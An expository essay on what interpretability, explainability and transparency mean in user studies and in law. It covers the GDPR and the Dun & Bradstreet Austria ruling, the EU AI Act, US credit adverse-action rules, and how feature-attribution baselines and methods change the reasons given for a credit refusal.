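Psychological theory cannot show whether a model that engineers consider simple helps its users. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. They argued that users' behaviour should decide what counts as interpretable. They also argued that interpretability cannot be measured directly, so researchers can only vary factors that may affect it and measure what people can then do.

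Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that, like the lender's, was a weighted sum. Some used a model with two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others used one with eight. Within each group, some could see the weights while others saw only a black box. Everyone saw the same apartments and, with small exceptions, the same predictions, so differences in behaviour came from how the model was presented.

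In the first two experiments, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. People who saw the two-input formula were clearly the best at guessing its predictions. But they followed the model no more closely than people with the eight-input black box, although following it would have made their estimates more accurate. People who saw all eight weights had the most trouble guessing the predictions and made the largest errors on ordinary apartments, though the researchers had not planned this comparison.

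They had also included apartments that the model would misprice. It added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. One might expect a person who understood the formula to notice the error.

| Experiment | Participants | Main change | Effect of seeing the weights on correcting the overpriced apartment |
|---|---|---|---|
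| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Worse |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical US levels | Worse |
| 3 | 1,000 | Participants estimated every price before meeting the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Some participants saw a warning about unusual apartments | Worse without the warning; no significant difference with it |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the weights overloaded people with information and distracted them from the odd layout. The fourth experiment supports this, because a simple warning removed the disadvantage. This result also means that the harm depends on how an interface presents a model, so transparency doesn't have to cause it.

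People could therefore predict the two-input formula's output, which is one of Doshi-Velez and Kim's human-grounded tests, but the formula did not help them catch the model's mistakes. The researchers did benefit from transparency, because they could read the model's weights and work out which apartments it would misprice. Their participants were laypeople working on a single pricing task, and some may have distrusted a model that used only two of the eight facts they were shown. Experienced loan officers might do better.

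### What later experiments add

Later work mostly confirms that readable models and explanations do not reliably improve decisions. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), participants predicted demand for rental bikes. Their average error was 108.75 with a transparent model and 115.90 with a black box, but the difference was not statistically significant. The transparent groups did slightly better throughout, so a small benefit from transparency remains possible.

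*How explainable AI affects human performance* reviews 68 user studies of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a network. The maps sometimes improved performance, but studies often found no effect or even worse performance. They helped less often when people had to judge the image than when they had to judge the AI. Similarly, in the apartment study, seeing a simple formula helped people predict the model's output but not the actual price.

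The form of an explanation also matters. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) notes that earlier studies conflict over whether people do better with rules or with weighted sums. In its preliminary work with 24 participants, some people used the weights to approximate the whole calculation, while others used the same weights to reason from the contributions of individual features.

People may also want something other than an explanation. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants could read both an AI system's explanations and the documents it had used. They overwhelmingly rated the documents more useful, whether or not the AI's advice was correct. A loan applicant might likewise most want to see the record of missed payments, to check whether it is wrong.

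### What human-centred definitions leave vague

Given these results, a definition based on people should say which people and what they should be able to do, but few do. In *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, Zhang, An and colleagues (2025) reviewed 100 articles that reported 121 user studies of search engines, recommenders and similar systems. They sorted the keywords in the articles' definitions under five questions: where an explanation is needed, why, to whom, what it contains and how it affects the user. The table gives the most frequent keywords for explainability, with their counts, and applies each question to the loan.

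| Question | Most frequent keywords | What the lender still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Where? | model (9), system (9), decision (6) | Whether to explain the formula or this refusal |
| Why? | understand (9), ability (7) | Whether the reader should predict scores, find errors or improve an application |
| To whom? | human (9), user (8) | Whether to write for the applicant, the loan officer or an auditor |
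| What? | information (7), item (4), recommendation (4) | Whether to give weights, reasons or records |
| How? | present (2) | What the letter has to achieve |

"Understand" is the most frequent goal, but the apartment experiments show that people can understand a model well enough to predict it and still miss its errors. The word "human" doesn't narrow down who the explanation is for. The answers to "how?" are the least detailed, and their few words, such as "present" and "describe", refer to what the explanation does, not to any result for the person.

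Word counts are a crude measure, since an article may define "user" carefully elsewhere. But the studies were often vague about their participants too, and only 34 of the 121 reported how much participants knew about AI. The review also covers a limited part of social science. The expert panel behind the 2022 taxonomy also collected sociological, ethical and labour-rights definitions.

### When a satisfying explanation is false

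Developers have a strong reply, because people can understand an explanation, find it useful and be satisfied with it even when it is wrong about the model. Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a neural network that refuses almost everyone from the applicant's district. The letter still gives missed payments as the reason. This explanation is simple, it cites something unusual, and the applicant can act on it. But after paying every bill on time for two years, the applicant applies again and is refused.

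Miller's evidence shows why such a letter would convince people. In experiments by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, participants tended to prefer a single disease that explained all of a patient's symptoms to several diseases that explained them together, even when the combination was more likely. Miller accepts that truth matters, and Grice's rules forbid saying what one believes to be false. But he also suggests that a less likely, more convincing explanation may sometimes be better if the aim is to win people's trust or get them to act in a positive way. A developer trying to find a fault needs the more likely explanation, and a refused applicant has little reason to accept a less likely one because it is more convincing.

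Asking people how satisfied they are with an explanation does not reliably show whether they understand the AI. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 200 participants learn to predict a simulated AI's decisions from highlighted sections of a graph. The researchers had built the AI's rule themselves, so they could set how much of the highlighting fell in the right place, at 100, 85, 70 or 55%. Participants predicted less accurately at 70% and 55% than at 100%, while the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Their ratings of their own experience tracked their accuracy only when the highlighting was fully correct, and users of a real model have no way of knowing whether it is.

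The lender's developers could check the letter by removing the missed payments from the application and running it through the network again. If the network still rejects the application, the letter gave the wrong reason, even if the applicant found it clear. But a letter that passes this check may still be hard to understand. Even when the highlighting was fully correct, only some of Baer and colleagues' participants predicted the AI's decisions well above chance, and some of those who did described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used.

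## What laws and regulators require under these words

Two European Union (EU) laws supply some of the power needed to demand a true letter when an applicant receives a clear but false one. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, governs the use of personal data, and the European Parliament and Council's *EU AI Act* (2024) governs AI systems. Their articles set out who must tell whom about a system and, with varying clarity, what the recipient should then be able to do. Neither law defines interpretability, explainability or transparency.

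### "Meaningful information about the logic involved"

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it or the person has explicitly agreed to it. A lender that relies on the contract or on consent must still let the applicant ask for human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

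Those rights are of little use to someone who doesn't know why a lender refused them a loan. Under Article 15(1)(h), a person can ask the organisation responsible for their data whether it makes such decisions. If it does, it must provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the significance and expected consequences for that person. Articles 13 and 14 require the organisation to give the same information without being asked.

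For years, lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR's requirements for meaningful information and safeguards amounted to a right to an explanation. The word "explanation" appears only in recital 71, part of the preamble, which can guide how the law is interpreted but cannot create rights. Nannini's *Habemus a Right to an Explanation* describes two camps. Selbst and Powles, among others, argued that the requirements together created a binding right. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued that people had only a narrower right to be told that an automated system existed and how it worked in general.

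The disagreement was partly about whether explanations should be local or global, although the regulation uses neither term. Schneeberger, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Tower of Babel in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, found that some scholars read "the logic involved" as the reasons for one decision (local), while others read it as a general account of the factors a system uses (global). They expected the EU's highest court to prefer the general account. One of the court's advisers had recently written that organisations need to disclose only the factors and their weights "at an aggregated level", but had also asked for the reasons behind "a certain result", which sounds local.

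### A refused phone contract

The Court of Justice of the European Union answered this question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused to give a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her insufficiently creditworthy.

Dun & Bradstreet had produced the assessment but had not itself refused the contract. Article 22 still applied to it. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the Court had held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if someone else draws strongly on it.

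The company told CK that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. The information she received, including a score, suggested that her credit was very good, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal. An Austrian federal court found in October 2019 that the company had not told her enough. But the City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing that decision, held that the company had met its obligation, although it had given her nothing more. CK went to court again.

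The Viennese court asked an expert what the company had to disclose to CK. The expert's minimum list was her data, the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted CK to have a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's account. With this information, CK could have worked through the calculation herself, which is close to what Lipton meant by simulatability.

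The Court of Justice started from the article's wording, which differs between the EU's languages. The Dutch and Portuguese versions use words for "useful" and the Romanian version a word for "relevant", while the wording of the Spanish and Polish versions puts more emphasis on the information's importance. The English "meaningful" can mean intelligible or of some value. The Court treated these senses as complementary and took all of them into account. It interpreted "logic" the same way, drawing on the Czech and Polish versions, which use words for "procedure" and "principles".

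The Court then reasoned that the information is meant to help people contest a decision, which they cannot do effectively unless they understand the reasons for it. It concluded that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result, which the company had to give in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form. This right is broader than Schneeberger and colleagues had expected because it covers both how the mechanism worked and the result in her case.

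Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard by itself, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. But the complexity of a system does not excuse an organisation from explaining it. The Court also cited guidelines from European data protection authorities, under which an organisation does not necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm.

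The Court added that, for profiling of this kind, a national court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, though the judgment does not use the term. The Court did not require every organisation to provide one.

The words "actually applied" matter most to a person who has received a false explanation. Dun & Bradstreet had to explain any difference between its real profile of CK and the result it had given her. But the Court did not order the company to give her the list of comparison scores that the expert had recommended. A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The Court held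 that EU law does not allow a rule like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

This arrangement gives different audiences different amounts of detail. Nannini describes a similar proposal by the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, in which individuals receive meaningful information while regulators and outside experts get deeper access. An engineer at the authority might need the formula to check that the explanation is true, while CK needs an account she can use to object.

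### The four letters under the ruling

The Court's reasoning can be applied to the four answers that the invented lender might give, assuming that no employee reviewed the refusal.

Sending only the formula and the pass mark would be risky, because the right also covers the result and the applicant would have to do the arithmetic to find out what had happened to their application. The risk remains even though the Court objected to complex formulas and a weighted sum of three inputs is not complex.

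The applicant learns more about the result from the feature attribution, which singles out the missed payments. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), its press release on the case, the Court of Justice of the European Union said that people must be able to understand which of their data an organisation used and how. An attribution helps with both. However, it compares the applicant with an average, which the lender's formula never does, so it could misrepresent the procedure "actually applied" unless the letter explained the baseline.

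The Court expressly suggested only one of the four kinds of answer, the counterfactual. A letter that mentioned only missed payments would still be incomplete, because the applicant must be able to understand which personal data the lender used, and that data also included income and years at the address.

The general description of the procedure is closest to the Court's wording, but it could be sent unchanged to every refused applicant. Combining it with the counterfactual would probably be safest. The letter could list the three facts, show which raise or lower the score, and give this application's score of 54 and the required 70. It could also list changes that would have been enough, such as two fewer missed payments.

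No court has ruled on such a letter, and a national court would have to decide whether it was adequate. But the lender could write it without first deciding whether engineers would call it an interpretation or an explanation.

### Four duties in the AI Act

The GDPR applies to the lender because the lender processes personal data automatically, even if the method is simple. The AI Act applies only to AI systems, which it defines as systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs. If the lender's staff chose all the weights by hand, the Act might not cover the formula. It would cover the neural network from the previous section, which learned to refuse people from one district.

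The Act sorts systems by risk and lists credit scoring of individuals as a high-risk use. It places duties on the provider, which develops a system or puts it on the market, and on the deployer, which uses it. If the lender bought its network from a software company, that company would be the provider and the lender would be the deployer. Four articles contain the main duties relevant to the disputed words.

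| Provision | Who must act | Who benefits | What they should get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | Provider of a high-risk system | Deployer | A system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately |
| Article 14 | Provider and deployer of a high-risk system | People who oversee the system | The ability to interpret its output correctly |
| Article 50 | Provider or deployer, depending on the system | People who encounter the system or its output | Notice that they are dealing with a chatbot or with artificial content |
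| Article 86 | Deployer of a listed high-risk system | Person affected by a decision | A clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

Transparency means two things in this table. Under *Article 13* of the AI Act, it is a property of a system's operation that lets a professional user interpret the output, while under Article 50 it means disclosure. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a commentary on the Act, explains that the disclosure duties respond to the risk of impersonation or deceit. A bank's chatbot could meet the duty by telling customers that it is a machine, even if nobody at the bank knew how it chose its words. According to one of the Act's recitals, meeting the transparency obligations does not show that using a system is lawful.

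"Interpret" is also ambiguous, and Article 13 does not specify which meaning the provider must support. A loan officer who sees a score of 0.31 might interpret it by learning that it is an estimated probability of default and that such estimates are unreliable for people with short credit histories. This is close to Broniatowski's sense of the word, but many engineers would expect the officer to learn something about the network's internals.

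Lawyers have argued that a good manual may be enough to satisfy Article 13, which requires instructions for use covering matters such as a system's purpose, its accuracy and the circumstances in which it may create risks. Schneeberger and colleagues cite a study for the European Commission which concluded that documentation, scenarios and training materials could satisfy the draft article without any technical method of explanation. On this reading, a provider could comply without telling the loan officer why a particular applicant received a low score.

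Article 14 goes a little further by requiring that the people who oversee a system be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account the available interpretation tools and methods. It also calls for them to remain aware that they may rely too much on the system. The apartment-price experiments suggest that an overseer can meet one aim without the other, because they might understand how a model reached its output and still miss its mistakes.

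Article 86 is the closest provision to the GDPR's right to an explanation, but it covers different cases. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on a system's output, even if a human makes the final decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. A fully automatic refusal therefore falls mainly under the GDPR, while a refusal by an officer who weighed the score against other evidence would fall under Article 86. If the officer simply followed the score, the SCHUFA ruling might bring the refusal under the GDPR.

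### What happened to the missing definitions

Article 3 of the AI Act defines dozens of terms, including "AI system", "provider", "deployer" and "AI literacy", but not "transparent", "interpret" or "explanation". Recital 27 comes closest to defining transparency. It describes AI systems that allow appropriate traceability and explainability. Under the recital, people should also know when they are dealing with AI, deployers should know what a system can and cannot do, and affected persons should know their rights.

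That description comes from the 2019 ethics guidelines of an expert group set up by the European Commission. According to Schneeberger and colleagues, the guidelines divided transparency into traceability, explainability and communication. The recital therefore makes explainability a part of transparency but does not define it. An engineer who follows Lipton in treating transparency and post-hoc explanation as alternatives would find both under the heading of transparency.

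The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act required high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to "interpret" their output. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, proposed "understand" instead. Schneeberger and colleagues considered this equally vague, which seems right, because neither text specified what someone who understood a system should be able to do.

The European Parliament went further. Its June 2023 version proposed defining transparency as using all technical means available under the "generally acknowledged state of art" to make the output interpretable by the provider and the user. Schneeberger and colleagues welcomed this as an important step towards precise terms. The definition would have let the requirement grow stricter as methods improved. But Parliament did not say what made an output interpretable, so its definition relied on another disputed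 word. Elsewhere it asked only that users know "generally" how the system works, which might not have required any technical explanation.

Neither proposal survived in the main text of Article 13, which kept "interpret" and changed "users" to "deployers". "Understand" survived in the AI Act's preamble. Under Recital 72, deployers should be able to understand how a system works, while under Article 13 they should be able to interpret its output. Another recital, on AI literacy, uses different verbs for different audiences. It refers to suitable ways to interpret a system's output, and to the knowledge affected persons need to understand how decisions will affect them. These passages don't show whether the change of verb is deliberate.

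Parliament had more success with the right to an explanation, which the Commission's draft did not contain. *Explainability in AI Policies* (Nannini, Balayn and Smith, 2023) records that Parliament's legal affairs committee proposed one in September 2022, but the Council's text two months later left it out. Parliament revived it as Article 68c, which would have entitled people to an explanation of the system's role, the main parameters of the decision and the related input data. Schneeberger and colleagues thought this would probably require a feature attribution for the individual case. The final Article 86 keeps the system's role but replaces the parameters and data with "the main elements of the decision taken". A lender could meet that wording with a much less technical explanation, though a court may interpret it as requiring more.

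Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 to simplify its implementation. Article 13 now applies to the listed high-risk uses, such as credit scoring, from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. It applies to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

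Article 86 is in a separate chapter of the Act on remedies, so a delay to the requirements for high-risk systems does not automatically postpone it. The original date for that chapter was also 2 August 2026. If the right to an explanation takes effect before Article 13 does, a lender will have to explain decisions based on systems whose providers do not yet have to make the output interpretable.

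### Specific reasons in American credit law

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle applicants who are refused credit to a statement of the specific, principal reasons. This duty is much older than modern machine learning and applies whether a person or a model made the decision. It does not depend on a definition of AI or interpretability.

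Under Regulation B, a creditor also cannot merely tell applicants that they failed to reach the qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards. The lender's fourth answer, which describes the general procedure and says that the application fell short of the minimum, would therefore fail in the United States, although its wording is the closest to the EU ruling. Conversely, an American notice could list "missed payments" as a reason without describing the procedure or specifying how many fewer missed payments would have been enough for approval.

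Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a creditor that uses a scoring system may choose its reasons for denying credit by finding the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below average. The average may be that of all applicants or of those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. Both methods are simple feature attributions, and they differ only in the baseline.

The choice of baseline can change the reasons listed in the notice. Compared with the average applicant, the refused applicant in the loan example lost 16 points for missed payments, 4 for years at the address and 2 for income. Suppose that people who only just passed had an average income of 36,000, one missed payment and five years at their address, which gives a score of 50 + 18 − 8 + 10 = 70. Compared with them, the applicant would still lose 16 points for missed payments and would lose 2 for years at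 the address, but would gain 2 for having a higher income. Income would therefore be the third reason in a notice that used the average applicant as the baseline, but would not be a reason in one that used people who only just passed. Both lists would be correct for their baselines, and the applicant would probably never learn which baseline the lender had used.

In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that oversees these rules, issued guidance that creditors could not avoid giving specific reasons by saying their algorithms were too complex to explain. The Bureau withdrew dozens of its guidance documents in 2025, but Regulation B itself requires creditors to give specific reasons, whether or not there is guidance about algorithms.

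### How much of the model a law asks for

Bibal, Lognoul and colleagues, a Belgian group of computer scientists and lawyers, sorted such rules into four levels by how much information they require. The first level requires the main features behind a decision, which for the refused loan would be missed payments. The second requires all the features, which would add income and years at the address. The third requires an account of how the features combined to produce the decision, which would show how the applicant's three facts produced a score of 54. The fourth requires the whole model, which would be the formula and the pass mark.

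Some laws require more than others on this scale. American credit law and the EU's Digital Services Act are both near the first level. The Act requires online platforms to tell users the "main parameters" that determine why they see an advertisement and, where applicable, how to change them. The ruling in CK's case requires at least the second level, because people must be able to understand which of their data the organisation used. It also requires part of the third, because the organisation must explain the procedure that led to the result.

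But the higher levels do not necessarily include the lower ones. A lender that supplied its whole model would reach the fourth level and could still break EU law, because the Court of Justice judges an explanation by its clarity as well as its content. Counterfactuals do not fit neatly into any level, because someone can accurately state how different inputs would have changed the result without revealing how the model combines them. Bibal and colleagues' scale is therefore more useful to a developer deciding what information to extract from a model than to a lender deciding what to write.

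### What other policies count as transparency

Two reviews show how typical these examples are. Nannini, Balayn and Smith collected communications, reports, regulations and standards on AI from official sources in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom, starting in 2018. They identified common themes, then compared the documents with research on explanations to find what the policies had missed.

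Researchers who reviewed AI policies concluded that the policies often rely on coarse notions of explanation. Many documents recommended explainability without saying what kind, for whom or for what purpose. Even the term "end-users" was unclear, because it could mean the people who operate an AI system or those who receive its explanations, who may include applicants, developers and auditors.

The shortcomings differed between the EU, the US and the UK. Nannini and colleagues found that the GDPR and the draft AI Act lacked clear requirements for explanations to end users, and that revisions to the draft Act up to late 2022 had shifted the focus from those users to system traceability and oversight. US policy concentrated on research and innovation. In 2020, the British data protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute produced detailed guidance on explaining AI decisions, but it was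 not binding.

They also found that careful distinctions in one document could be missing from the next. NIST's 2023 framework for managing AI risks, its main guidance, refers to Broniatowski's report for the institute but gives only a brief overview of the terms, without specific requirements for different users.

Much of this review is out of date. It describes an unfinished AI Act, and the Court of Justice has since clarified the GDPR. Its method also relies on the researchers' judgement of which gaps matter. The observation about unspecified audiences is less dated, since Article 13 still doesn't specify what a deployer who can interpret an output should be able to do, beyond using it appropriately.

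Sloane and Wüllhorst (2025), in *A systematic review of regulatory strategies and transparency mandates in AI regulation*, gathered 138 laws and proposals from public databases and web searches, removed nine duplicates and coded the remaining 129 by hand. The texts dated from July 2016 to October 2023. They defined AI transparency as requirements to make information available about how AI systems function or operate, and sorted the 157 requirements they found into six types.

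| Type of requirement | Share of the 157 | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments | 35% | Evaluating a system's risks and effects |
| Disclosures | 27% | Telling people that an AI system is in use |
| Audits | 16% | Comparing a system's behaviour or use with what the rules require |
| Inventories | 13% | Listing the AI systems that an organisation uses |
| Human in the loop | 8% | Letting a person supervise or replace the system |
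| Red teaming | 1% | Attacking a system to find its flaws |

None of the six types is an explanation of an individual decision. A company could meet most of these requirements without making a model more understandable to outsiders. An inventory, for instance, may never become public. A proposed Illinois law would have required hospitals to tell patients about diagnostic algorithms and let them ask for a human assessment instead. It would not have required hospitals to explain the algorithm's diagnosis. Another 48 of the 129 texts contained no transparency requirement.

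These figures describe what lawmakers proposed more than what organisations have to do. Sloane and Wüllhorst report that 55% of the texts were inactive or not yet enacted, and that 116 of the 129 came from the United States. They also left out data protection laws that did not explicitly address AI, which probably removed some of the rules most likely to require an explanation of a decision. One of their main examples, a 2023 executive order by President Biden, has since been revoked. Still, the pattern fits Article 50 of the AI Act. Lawmakers often use "transparency" to mean information about the existence, risks and use of AI, whereas a machine-learning researcher would expect it to mean information about how a model works.

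### Whether lawmakers should leave the words open

Lawmakers have some good reasons not to define these words precisely. Laws usually last longer than explanation methods. If the GDPR's drafters had defined "meaningful information" in 2016 as a particular kind of feature attribution, lenders might still have to supply it after researchers had found it unreliable. Nannini and colleagues note that explanation methods often depend on the type of data, task and model, and that many do not accurately reflect what the model does. They call for more precise definitions, but also for policies flexible enough to change with the research.

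One law may also cover very different systems. The AI Act applies to credit scoring, medical devices and border control, and Article 13 requires an "appropriate type and degree of transparency". A radiologist examining a suspicious scan and a loan officer reviewing a credit score need different information. A definition of transparency specific enough to guide software design for one of them would probably be wrong for the other.

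Courts can supply a meaning later, as CK's case shows. When the ordinary sense of a phrase varied between languages, the Court of Justice settled its meaning by asking what people needed the information for. This worked because the GDPR states a purpose. Someone who receives an explanation must be able to express a view and contest the decision, so a court can ask whether a particular explanation makes that possible. Article 86 of the AI Act can be read the same way, because under its recital the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. Article 13 gives a court less to work with, because "use it appropriately" could cover anything from reading a manual correctly to spotting a mistaken prediction.

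Waiting for courts to interpret the law leaves everyone uncertain. CK, who had been refused a contract for €10 a month, won her case in the Austrian federal court in October 2019, but the ruling on what that entitled her to came more than five years later. Even then, the Court of Justice only told the court in Vienna how to interpret the law and left it to decide the dispute. Most refused applicants would give up long before that, and a company that had given a poor explanation could reasonably expect them to.

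Schneeberger and colleagues point out that providers often have to assess their own compliance with the AI Act, so they bear the economic risk of misreading an undefined requirement. Court rulings would clarify such requirements only case by case and over many years. European standards are meant to supply the missing technical detail sooner.

Specialists who work with the Act make similar complaints. For *From Regulation to Interaction*, Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci (2025) interviewed eight experts in law, compliance and AI between December 2024 and March 2025. Several said that the Act did not specify what counts as transparent or interpretable, and feared that companies would adopt easy but ineffective explanations just to satisfy it. But some wanted different rules for different industries, and the interviewees broadly agreed that explanations must depend on the user. A single detailed definition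 for every sector would therefore not give them what they asked for.

This is weak evidence that vague wording leads to empty compliance. Dhaini and colleagues approached 50 people, and those who agreed may have had stronger views than the rest. Several worked for consultancies or AI companies, which may have their own reasons to want clearer rules. Above all, the requirements for high-risk systems did not yet apply, so the interviewees were predicting what companies would do. Article 13 has been postponed to December 2027 at the earliest, so nobody can yet compare those predictions with how providers behave under it.

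## How mismatched terms cause errors and costs

The experts who worried about Article 13 were predicting harm, but in other settings people have already used a disputed term to ask for one thing and received another. Some lost time before noticing the misunderstanding, and others were offered tools that did not supply the information they needed. A company can also exploit an unclear term to choose which reasons it gives a customer. The evidence for these effects ranges from first-hand reports to guesswork. Unclear terms are also rarely the only cause, since clearer definitions would not stop a lender from hiding its reasons.

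### Tools for users nobody asked

Researchers often justify work on interpretable models by claiming that doctors won't accept a diagnosis without an explanation. Lipton (2017), in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, complained that few of these researchers had asked doctors what they wanted. A doctor who wants evidence that a model works on patients like theirs might instead get a model with fewer parameters or a picture of what a network responded to. According to Lipton, researchers sometimes offered only an appealing visualisation as proof that a model was interpretable.

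Some people want things that no explanation method can provide. If they want whoever decides on a loan to understand what a loan is, explaining the lender's formula will not satisfy them, because the formula only adds up numbers. Researchers who have not asked people what they want may keep improving explanations for people who object to using a model at all.

Lipton's article is an opinion piece. He made up the quotation about the doctor to represent a common argument, and he bases his comparison with policy researchers on "subjective experience". *What Do People Really Want When They Say They Want "Explainable AI?"* (2020) provides better evidence, from 40 interviews and two focus groups that Andrea Brennen conducted over nine months. Brennen found that inconsistent terminology was hindering discussion of explainable AI. People wanted it for several purposes, including debugging models,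 understanding bias and building trust, and the available tools served some of these purposes better than others.

Developers were probably the best served. Bhatt et al. (2020) reported that developers were using explanation methods to debug their own models, but that much of the research on explaining models had yet to reach end users or regulators.

Balayn, Corti and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Stakeholders' Perceptions and Needs Across the LLM Supply Chain*, interviewed 71 people who developed or used large language models across ten private organisations, including engineers, lawyers, product managers and end users. They asked participants about their work and their concerns about harm before asking about "explainability" and "transparency". The table shows some of the information participants discussed.

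| Information | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Design decisions behind the language model | 53% |
| The system's rationale for an output | 47% |
| Basic explanations about the model | 24% |
| The model's limits | 22% |
| The handling of customers' data | 20% |
| An explanation of an output based on the input and other information the model used | 20% |

A feature attribution would help most directly with the last row. It might provide part of the rationale in the second row, but it would contain no information about design decisions or customers' data.

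A researcher who had asked only about explainability would also have missed some needs. Developers wanted to know which customers' data they had the right to use, but they mentioned this when discussing model training and evaluation, not explainability. Balayn and colleagues therefore suggest that future studies also ask people what information they need without using either term.

These interviews document a gap between what people need and what the tools provide, but they don't follow a project from a misunderstood request to a failed product. Balayn and colleagues also recruited participants through their own professional network. If such a failure occurred, an organisation would have paid for a tool and people would still lack the information they needed. A common definition might not prevent this, because a developer can know exactly what a feature attribution is and still build one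 for a lawyer who needs to know where the training data came from.

### One formula, several lists of reasons

When a law requires the "principal reasons" for a refusal, developers have to decide how to calculate them. The previous section showed that the choice of baseline can add or remove a reason, and other baselines change the list even more.

Suppose the lender compares the refused applicant with someone who has an income of 60,000, one missed payment and four years at the same address. This person scores 50 + 30 − 8 + 8 = 80, so the shares must add up to −26 instead of −22. The lender could instead choose someone who passed despite three missed payments because they earn 80,000. If that person has also spent four years at the same address, they score 50 + 40 − 24 + 8 = 74.

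| Baseline | Score | Income | Missed payments | Years at address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant | 76 | −2 | −16 | −4 |
| Income 60,000, one missed payment, four years | 80 | −10 | −16 | 0 |
| Income 80,000, three missed payments, four years | 74 | −20 | 0 | 0 |

With the second baseline, income moves from third place to second and years at address drops out. With the third, income is the only reason left, so the applicant would learn nothing about the missed payments, even though two fewer would have been enough to get the loan. The formula, application and decision are the same in every row, and the arithmetic is correct.

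Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, found the same effect in a simulation with a more complex model. Their applicant had a recent serious delinquency (a long-overdue debt) and was using 53% of the available revolving credit, such as credit cards. The delinquency was the main reason for the lower score when the applicant was compared with a broad sample of applicants who had only just passed. The main reason became revolving credit use when the comparison group was passing applicants who had more similar delinquency histories and used 27% of their revolving credit on average.

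They also distinguish both lists from how much a fact changes the estimated risk once everything else is known, which is another thing a credit analyst may mean by a reason. Suppose a credit file records the same delinquency twice. Removing either record doesn't change the estimate, because the other contains the same information, so by this measure neither record matters even though the delinquency does. An analyst and a compliance officer could therefore both ask for "the reason" and need different calculations.

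The baseline used to explain a refusal can be far from the approval threshold. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) gives an example in which the lender accepts applicants whose estimated probability of default is 25% or less, but the baseline for explaining refusals is 1.6%. The explanation therefore compares a refused applicant with a very safe one rather than with one who barely qualifies.

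### Methods that answer different questions

Some methods need a baseline and others don't, so a lender that has chosen a baseline has already chosen a type of method. Gradient, one of the simplest methods that don't need one, measures how fast the score changes as each input changes. For the lender's formula, it returns the weights: 0.5 for income, −8 for missed payments and 2 for years at address. Gradient × Input multiplies these weights by the applicant's own values, which gives 20, −24 and 8. The second most important factor is years at address under Gradient but income under Gradient × Input. Income counts in the applicant's favour under both methods, but against them when they are compared with the average applicant.

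Practitioners often get conflicting explanations of the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the explanations disagreed. One data scientist recalled a refused loan where bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

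The researchers then compared six methods on several kinds of data. The methods disagreed more about 1,000 loan applicants than about criminal defendants, possibly because the loan data had twenty features to rank and the defendant data had seven. Even with only seven features, 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods sometimes ranked them in broadly opposite orders when explaining a neural network.

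Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations to practitioners from universities and industry and asked which one they would rely on. They report that in 86% of responses, the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that many of these conflicts arise because the methods compute different quantities, so "it would be strange if they agreed". The paper proposes first checking that both methods explain the same output using the same features, then comparing their baselines and how they handle absent inputs, and measuring any approximation error. It treats a conflict as a substantive disagreement only if the conflict remains after these checks.

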